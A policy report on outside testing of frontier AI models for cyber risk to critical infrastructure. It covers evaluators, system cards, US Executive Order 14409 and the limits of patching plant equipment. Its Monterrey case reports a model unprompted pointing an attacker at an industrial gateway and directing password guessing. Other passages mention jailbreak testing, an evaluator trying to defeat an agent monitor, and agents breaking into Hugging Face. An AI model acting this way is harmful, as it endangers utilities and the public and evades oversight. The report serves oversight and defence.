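# Third-party assessment of frontier AI models before release for cyber risk to critical infrastructure

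## What a pre-release assessment is and why infrastructure is a special case

A pre-release assessment is a test of an AI model's risks by people who did not build it, before the public can use it. This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. The risk is that they help someone hack critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, health care, communications and financial systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. The third parties who test the models include government institutes, evaluators under contract, auditors, and the operators and suppliers of the infrastructure itself.

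The worry is based on abilities that models have already demonstrated. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, so he speaks for firms with a stake in how lawmakers interpret these results. He also made the point that matters most here, that an agent able to find unknown flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner.

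### Two things called a preview

People use the word "preview" for two activities that have different products.

In a pre-release assessment, an outside body such as UK AISI or the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) receives the model, sets it hacking tasks and judges how dangerous its release would be. The judgement makes infrastructure such as the water supply safer only if somebody acts on it, perhaps by delaying the release or strengthening the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters that block requests, and account monitoring.

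In defender early access, a company such as a power utility or a maker of network equipment uses the model before release to find and fix flaws in its own code and systems. The company does not have to judge whether the model should be released. An assessment has done its job once it uncovers an alarming capability, but early access achieves little if the flaws it finds are still open on release day. A list of those unfixed flaws would also be useful to any attacker who stole it.

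One programme can still do both, because a defender's record of repairs also shows what the model can do. In his testimony, Meserole supports his claim that frontier agents can find new vulnerabilities on their own by citing a Mozilla post about hardening its Firefox browser with Anthropic's red team, staff who attack systems to test them. The work that made the browser safer also gave Congress evidence about AI capability. US Executive Order 14409 also combines the two, since it defines "covered" models by a cyber threshold from a classified process and provides for selected "trusted partners" to have early access to them. Repair work is a rough measure, though, because the number of flaws a company finds depends on how buggy its code was and how long its engineers looked. An examiner who wants to compare models therefore needs targets that stay the same from one model to the next.

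### From finished training to general release

After a model finishes training, the developer's own staff test it first, using standard exercises and simulated networks. Outside assessors can start at this stage, or earlier if the developer gives them a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). Starting early leaves the most time to make changes, but further training may alter the model, in which case the findings apply to a version that no customer will use.

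The developer then adds and adjusts safeguards, which is a natural time for outside tests. An evaluator can test the model with safeguards off to learn what it can do, or with them on to learn what a misuser could get from it. A model might appear dangerous with safeguards off and harmless with them on, so a result means little unless the evaluator states which condition applied.

Some developers next give access only to selected organisations, usually including defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are examples. Evaluators can keep testing during this stage and can also draw on reports from real use. The last stage is general release. Anyone can then study the model, but a bad finding comes too late to prevent the first misuse. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can still close accounts or withdraw the product, but one that has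 published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them.

Real releases are less orderly than this. Stages overlap, a developer may stop at restricted access for months, and a new version restarts the process. The developer also controls most of an assessor's access. In June 2026, Meserole described the channels between American developers and CAISI as voluntary.

Unlike a model's safeguards, the repairs that operators make during restricted access still protect them when attackers use a different model. Meserole warns of "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies its abilities without its safeguards. If the rival then publishes the copy, attackers can use it for requests that the original model would refuse.

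### Why plants are harder to protect than offices

That argument holds only if the operator can close the flaw, which is hard in much of critical infrastructure. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. A typical example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps or valves according to a stored program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that OT exists in all critical infrastructures. OT once ran in isolation on specialised equipment. Operators have since moved to ordinary network technology and connected their plants to their offices, so an intruder in the billing system may now be able to reach the pumps.

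NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how OT differs from office IT and repeatedly cites the age of the equipment. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while plant equipment often lasts 10 to 15. A whole plant system can run for more than 20 years, by which time the vendor may no longer issue patches. Many older devices have no encryption, error logs or password protection, and some lack the memory to add them.

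When a patch exists, both the vendor and the operator must test it thoroughly before the operator installs it. The operator must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, because the industrial process runs continuously and the system usually cannot be rebooted on demand like an office computer. Some vendors also withdraw support if a customer installs another company's security software without their approval.

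Plant networks are also sensitive to traffic. Control messages have to arrive on time, and NIST warns that other traffic on the same network can use up resources they need and so disrupt the plant. An office security team can scan its network for weaknesses during a normal workday, but in a plant the scan itself may cause an incident. Control engineers therefore do not want an AI agent continuously probing a live system for flaws.

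Attacks on infrastructure can also have physical consequences. Office security programmes typically put confidentiality first, but in a plant, according to NIST, safety comes first, then availability, with confidentiality last. Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when readings pass a limit, so an attacker who controls a valve cannot necessarily cause an explosion. But some newer safety systems exchange data with the ordinary controls, which weakens the separation.

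Much of this equipment belongs to organisations with hardly any security staff. Meserole singles out small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers used to leave many of them alone because they were not worth the effort, but he expects that to change as the work is automated. A spree of attacks hit US water utilities in summer 2026, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reports that groups with links to Iran are suspected. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) argues that the federal government should support hands-on help for the smaller systems. That seems right, because access to a powerful model is of little use to a utility that has nobody to read its output.

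This affects how long defender early access has to last. A software company with a good engineering team might fix a flaw within days. A water utility may have to wait for its vendor to write the patch, test it, and then wait for the next planned shutdown to install it. A head start of a few weeks could be enough for the software company but almost no help to the utility.

### The Monterrey intrusion

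In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the municipal water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. The break-in was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, counted nine victim agencies and stolen data that included 195 million identities and tax records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 organisations plus the utility.

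Gambit brought in Dragos, an industrial security firm, to look at the utility. Its analysts went through more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack scripts written by AI models. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used two commercial products for different tasks. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed; the main tool ran to 17,000 lines. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. OpenAI confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material, and said it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, 2026). The techniques were all publicly known, but Dragos found the speed significant because tool-building that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

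The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network and had not mentioned industrial equipment. But Claude picked out a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. It rated the gateway a high-value target because of its likely connection to the water system. Two rounds of automated password guessing then failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached or even saw any control system.

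Accounts differ on who led the attempt. SecurityWeek reports that Claude recommended and directed the password attack, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attacker ordered an attack after Claude mentioned the gateway. In both accounts, Claude pointed out the gateway unprompted.

Dragos has a commercial interest in advising operators to monitor their industrial networks, because it sells that monitoring. But it also concludes that current models bring no new industrial attack capability, and that it does not see autonomous AI attacks on plants in its investigations. Those findings are easier to believe because they do not help its sales. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information, similarly concludes that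 the models in this case lowered the skill an attacker needs but did not change the techniques.

Help Net Security goes further, arguing that such attacks have long been rare because they require knowledge of the physical process. It compares two cases from 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration set valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants, by contrast, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part that would operate the equipment. On this view, Claude supplied the knowledge that attackers usually lack when it explained to an attacker at Monterrey what the gateway was.

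The first half of that argument is persuasive, but the second goes too far. Recognising a gateway takes familiarity with industrial products, much of which can be gained from vendors' documentation. Knowing which valve setting will wreck a compressor takes engineering knowledge, and nothing at Monterrey shows that Claude supplied any. Direct tests are needed to find out whether models can. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports such tests on controllers of the kind water utilities use.

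In August 2026, five US agencies warned of scripts written with AI help to target a family of industrial controllers used in energy, water, chemicals, food and other sectors (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The agencies judge that the attackers are probably still scouting and preparing, but list equipment damage and safety incidents among the possible results. They also say AI has dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to build such tools, which is a stronger statement than Dragos made in May. The weaknesses are again known ones, on devices that owners have left exposed or poorly protected.

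To catch what happened in Monterrey, an assessment would have to put the model in an ordinary office network, leave industrial equipment out of the instructions, and record whether the model's output pointed to any. The obvious test, telling a model to break into a controller, would have missed it because the attacker did not know there was anything industrial to break into.

### Why developers' own tests may not be enough

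A developer could run that test itself, and developers do test their models for hacking ability. Part of the problem is a conflict of interest. A finding of serious risk can delay a launch or force safeguards that irritate paying customers, and the same company chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and decides when to stop. Even an honest team will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model if it gives up after an ordinary effort. But a developer also has a lot to lose if its model helps to poison a town's water, and it knows the model better than any outsider can. Its tests may well be the most thorough available, but outsiders can't tell unless some of them are given access.

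Even a perfectly disinterested developer may lack the expertise to assess risks to infrastructure. NIST observes that working out the physical effects of an OT failure often takes both OT specialists and experts in the particular process, such as refrigeration or water treatment. An AI company may employ excellent hackers but none of these specialists. Meserole, speaking for the industry, concedes something similar. He told the subcommittee that many public hacking benchmarks are near the point where models score too high for the results to be informative, and that what matters is whether abstract skill turns into real risk. He wants expert-led exercises built around realistic threats. A perfect score on CyBench is very little help in judging whether a model could disrupt a utility's chlorine pumps.

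Governments also know things that developers do not. The August warning named the controllers that attackers were pursuing, the sectors they favoured and what they seemed to be preparing for. Agencies have this kind of information before they publish it, and presumably never publish some of it. A government institute with access to classified intelligence can base its tests on what hostile states are attempting, which a developer without that access has to guess.

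Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator under contract may want the next contract, and an operator with early access will want to keep it. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also gives people another opportunity to steal or misuse it, so a developer has a legitimate security reason, as well as a self-interested one, to keep the number small.

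## How developers choose and engage independent evaluators

A private evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, and developers' own policies mostly leave that choice open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes three of these policies. Anthropic has outside parties evaluate its models "as appropriate", OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind uses external evaluations "as appropriate". A company could comply with any of these policies and still release a model without outside testing.

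A developer that decides an outside test is worthwhile picks an evaluator, and the two agree on scope and confidentiality. The developer supplies a version of the model, and the evaluator reports what it found. The developer then decides what to put in the system card, the safety report it issues with the model.

### Deciding that an outside test is worthwhile

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the industry's own account of these practices. It describes what member companies do or have considered doing, but sets no binding standard. It gives three purposes for bringing in outside evaluators: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

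Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test in which the model scored just below a danger threshold. Reruns often reveal coding errors in the original test, or scores that change when someone rewords the prompt slightly, but they require a nearly identical model and the exact original procedure, which developers often find hard to provide. An assessor might also ask whether a hacking exercise measures attack skill or only puzzle-solving, or check the whole argument from test results to release decision for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

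Robustness means that assessors use their own methods. They may run their own set of tasks, or try to break the safeguards as a criminal would. Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, such as experienced hackers who can judge whether an attack that succeeded in the laboratory would work against a real company.

These purposes produce different evidence, although a system card may describe all of them as external testing. An assessor who only confirms the developer's work will probably miss a threat that the developer never considered. At the water utility in Monterrey, Claude picked out an industrial gateway that the attacker had not asked about. Rerunning the developer's standard hacking tests would not reveal this behavior unless one of them already covered it, but an assessor free to design new tests might find it. A specialist brought in to supplement the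 developer's work might also think of it, but would be working within the developer's process, not judging the developer's claims.

The forum also divides a developer's risk assessment into two stages, and outsiders can contribute to both. A capability assessment tests whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and a mitigation assessment evaluates whether they reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

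According to the forum, outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, or when its safeguards are of a new type. For a model far below the threshold, limited confirmation may be enough. This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but it relies on the developer's own tests to show how close the model is to the threshold. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will therefore not see the main reason to seek outside assessment.

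### Picking the evaluator

The forum wants assessors to have expertise in the risk at hand and rigorous methods, which includes being open about the limits of their results. It also expects them to show that they can protect confidential material before they receive any. Other qualities depend on the job. An assessor confirming a developer's work must be able to spot conclusions that go beyond the data, while one testing robustness needs methods that differ from the developer's.

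No established licence or accreditation certifies that an evaluator meets these criteria, so each developer judges for itself. Many return to firms they know. OpenAI lists Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, among the outside evaluators in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, and names it again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September. OpenAI writes in the later card that it has longstanding relationships with the firms that attack its safeguards, and that working together over several launches lets those firms learn its policies and refine their methods.

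An evaluator that works for the same developer repeatedly can give successive models the same tasks and measure the change. The drawbacks are that the evaluator wants the next contract and may come to share the developer's view of which threats matter.

Evaluators also choose which systems to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators with limited capacity prioritize by how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from assessing it. A less prominent developer may therefore struggle to find an evaluator for a routine update.

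### From contract to findings

Evaluators and developers almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues. The contract sets the scope of the test, the evaluator's access and the right to publish. Regulators and the public usually don't see it, which makes gaps in a published report hard to interpret. If an evaluator reports nothing about industrial equipment, an outsider cannot tell whether the contract excluded it, the evaluator ran out of time, or nobody thought of it.

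The contract may also leave the test unprotected, because companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's material. A later model could then score well because it was trained on the questions, and the evaluator would have to build a new test to find out whether that had happened.

Evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and Brundage and colleagues say that the window often shrinks to days. They contrast this with certification in aviation and nuclear safety, which takes months. A single attempt at an attack can take more than a day. In OpenAI's in-house testing of Astra, experts had the model try to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator with a week could run only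 a handful of such attempts in sequence, so it would need enough computing power to run many at once.

Published durations are easier to find for engagements in which evaluators work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe two from 2026. One employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases show that even prominent engagements can be small, although neither was a pre-release test of hacking ability.

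The developer must also decide which version of the model to supply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company saves checkpoints ("snapshots") during training and also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, and that some providers substitute a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy. An evaluator who can reach the model only over the internet may be unable to detect such changes, and could mistake a drop in performance halfway through for a limit on the model's ability.

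Who needs to be told about a finding depends on what the evaluator has found. If the evaluator has bypassed the safeguards, the developer needs to know exactly how. OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them and fix the weakness. If the model has discovered a flaw in another company's software, that company needs to be told. Irregular took responsibility for reporting the flaws that Astra found in its tests. For infrastructure operators, this reporting may be the most immediately useful result of the engagement, since a utility that runs the affected database benefits from the patch whatever happens to the model.

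### What the system cards disclose

Astra's card shows both of the forum's stages. Irregular tested capability, and four other private firms tested the safeguards.

Irregular tested Astra on three sets of tasks. In FrontierCyber, a model must attack real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios, compared with six for Sol. It also solved 20 of 22 shorter "Atomic" challenges. Astra found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the makers, in browsers, phones and databases. In its account of this work, OpenAI does not say how long the testing took or which checkpoint Irregular used.

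Irregular's own article, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, does not give those details either, but it includes two points that OpenAI's summary leaves out. OpenAI reports successful attacks on browsers without mentioning that Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such attacks. That detail makes the result less alarming, because an attacker would need a further flaw to take over an ordinary browser. OpenAI's summary also omits Irregular's overall judgement that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

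OpenAI does not appear to have been playing down the danger, since it placed Astra at the Critical level of its own cyber scale. Its in-house tests produced more alarming results than Irregular's. OpenAI's experts reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, and their test conditions differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular worked without public internet access. Outside tests are not always tougher than in-house ones, so a developer that relied on its contractor alone could underestimate its own model.

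OpenAI has not named the four firms that tested Astra's safeguards. They looked for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and knew more than an ordinary user would about what was blocking them. OpenAI reports that they found none that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to get past OpenAI's policies to count, and OpenAI then checked how much of its hacking ability the model retained.

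This result is only partly reassuring. OpenAI wrote the criteria, and its own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks, which it then took steps to block. It is unclear from the card whether those jailbreaks would have met the same criteria. The firms are also unnamed, so readers cannot judge their skill.

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, and it thanks external testers for sharing their results. The card reports five evaluations of hacking ability, along with cyber-range tests by UK AISI. Unless otherwise noted, the tests used the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards in place.

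One of the five evaluations is CyScenarioBench, which Irregular also ran on Astra. Using the same test makes it easier to compare models from rival companies. But if Anthropic ran it in-house, as it did most of the others, Anthropic also decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities. Sharing a test is cheaper than hiring an evaluator, but the assessment is much less independent.

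Google discloses less about who its testers are. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, and that outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors may talk about their work. Withholding a firm's name is harder to justify than withholding its methods, since publishing an attack can help others carry it out. Without the name, outsiders cannot check the firm's experience or ask it whether the summary of its work is fair.

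### What the rules require

The European Union asks for more than these voluntary policies do. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote from an appendix. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to conform to the binding EU AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that many developers had signed but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists the code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

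The requirement depends on whether the signatory can find qualified assessors, which Brundage and colleagues think may be difficult while there are so few. The code also limits the requirement through its criteria for "similarly safe" models. Brundage and colleagues mention these criteria when discussing how to avoid a full outside review of every small change without missing serious risks.

It is reasonable in principle to exempt developers from a new outside assessment when they cannot find a qualified evaluator or when a model is similar to its predecessor. The first exemption, though, weakens the rule where outside help matters most. A developer can probably find someone to run general hacking exercises, but is much less likely to find a team that can also judge attacks on a water plant. The exemption would be harder to abuse if developers had to publish whom they approached and what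 they offered. Similarity is also a difficult standard to apply to cyber risk, because a modest general improvement might be enough for a model to complete an attack that its predecessor could only begin.

Illinois takes a lighter approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. These two kinds of assessment match the forum's two stages. This provision requires only a description, so a developer that makes little use of outsiders before release could comply by saying so. The description still has some value, because customers and journalists can compare it with what the company does at its next launch. The law separately requires a yearly independent audit of compliance.

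### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far fewer resources. Most of these few hundred people do not work on hacking. Apollo concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio, another evaluator, concentrates on biology.

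According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. People who can hack are less scarce. Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their systems, and Brundage and colleagues describe that trade as mature. But an excellent penetration tester who gives the model poor tools and one quick attempt may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

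*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that the existing pool of evaluators also overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators they already contract. It cites earlier research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers. Some overlap is unavoidable because many people learn to work with frontier models at these companies, but it means that a developer that hires a second evaluator may not get a different perspective.

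Expertise in operational technology is probably harder to find. OpenAI's threat model for Astra lists the disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios. But the successful attacks that OpenAI and Irregular describe from Irregular's tests targeted browsers, phones and databases. FrontierCyber covers hardware as well as software, so it may include industrial devices, but neither company's account mentions any.

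No single evaluator needs every skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so a firm skilled in elicitation could work with an industrial security company such as Dragos and with engineers from a utility. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests certifying evaluators by sector. Certification would help a developer recognise a qualified team, but it would not increase the number of control engineers, who already have jobs running plants. A consortium seems more practical for now. It would need more than a few days with the model, because the hackers and the engineers would first have to agree on what a realistic attack looks like.

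Security clearances further limit which evaluators a developer can use. The forum says outside assessment may be especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise, but evaluators need clearance to do this work. Governments usually grant clearances only after background checks that take far longer than a typical test window, so a private firm must already have cleared staff when a model is ready or leave the classified work to a government institute. The staff figures that Brundage and colleagues give do not show how many evaluators hold a clearance or have worked in a plant.

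## Government review before release

Government testers often have clearances and intelligence that private evaluators lack, but they too need the developer's consent. An American developer can submit an unreleased model to the US government by signing an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as Anthropic and OpenAI first did in 2024. It can also take part in the classified review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, or give the model to UK AISI. All three arrangements are officially voluntary, but in summer 2026 the Trump administration also restricted two companies' models by other means.

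### The Commerce Department's agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its 2024 agreements gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not give the public access to the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

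Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up the industry. But it kept testing models, and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

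Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department said it had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

Under these agreements, a company gives CAISI a model before release and CAISI evaluates it. Officials from other parts of the government can also test the model through an interagency task force, in classified settings if necessary. CAISI and the company exchange information, which may lead to what NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can assess the model again after release, but the published descriptions include no power for it to delay a launch.

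The companies had their own reasons to agree. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies cannot carry out national security evaluations alone. They also faced possible mandatory vetting. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* described a plan under discussion that resembled the British approach and would have involved the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. According to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

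Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would apply under the new agreements. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote on LinkedIn that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them" and that CAISI should publish its threat models. This matters for infrastructure because different assumptions about the attacker require different tests. A test based on a state hacking team would measure whether the model speeds up experts, and might miss a case like the Monterrey intrusion. NIST later removed its press release about the May agreements, which made the official description harder to find.

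### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. According to an analysis by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same.

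The signed order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things. The order does not name CAISI, but it required the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

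One of the two is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. That phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, or also to deciding whether each model is covered. BGR reads it as giving the NSA director the final say on what is covered. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

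The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, subject to protections against leaks, theft by insiders and misuse of intellectual property. The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners who will get the model next, with the stated aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

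Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. But that statement applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give to government departments. The administration can still restrict a model if another law gives it the power.

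### What the 30 days mean

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which happens before general release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first of these partners. Many accounts of the order get the 30 days wrong. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, for example, correctly describes the review as voluntary but says that companies are to provide access to models up to 30 days before "releasing them", which most readers will take to mean public release.

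Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of power companies and software suppliers on 31 October, and might release it to the public in December or not at all. The developer could give the government access on 1 October, on 24 October, or never, and still comply with the order, because 30 days of early access is the maximum and taking part is optional.

Under the order's actual wording, the partners' time with the model is in addition to the government's, whereas the mistaken reading would make them share a single month before the public launch. But the order sets no minimum for the partners' period, so a developer could launch publicly a few days after giving them the model. A few days would be far too short for an operator that has to wait for a vendor's patch and a planned shutdown.

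Thirty days is still long for this field, where private evaluators often get only days. Whether it is long enough depends on how many people the government assigns. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking would get. The agency also lists ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It adds that participation creates its own risk, because federal systems holding sensitive details about many frontier models would be an attractive target for hackers.

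### Pressure outside the order

Within weeks of the signing, the administration went beyond the steps in the order. In late June, before the agencies had finished the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

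The Congressional Research Service recorded that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the government blocked Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. Other accounts describe the measure as an export control, or as a ban on giving the models to foreign nationals.

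The Next Web also reports that lists of early partners would need explicit government approval from then on. Previously, Anthropic had decided who joined Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had decided who could use its cyber model. An official told CNBC that the White House considers participation voluntary and that nobody in government approves a release. That accurately describes the order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened to Mythos 5. Companies that have seen a competitor lose access to its own market for weeks will probably feel they have to comply with the next request.

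### The framework stays secret

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Officials met the leading companies on 4 August to discuss it.

Reports conflict on how much the companies already knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

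The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and CBS News found no indication of when it might be published. Neither the government nor a company has to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios. He called the process "productive".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in early November.

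Some of this secrecy is justified. Campus Technology points out that a detailed hacking benchmark could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train on the tasks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* agrees that officials should withhold such details but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argues that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret process cannot do.

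A column in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, disputes that purpose. It argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the companies know more about AI safety than the government does. In its view, the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

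The order's text fits the Semafor view better, since it provides for protecting systems and choosing partners and contains nothing about informing the public. But the head start is also supposed to reach operators of critical infrastructure, most of whom have no access to classified material. A water utility does not need to see the benchmark's tasks, but it needs to know whether they include industrial equipment and how it can become a trusted partner. Publishing those two details would help an attacker very little.

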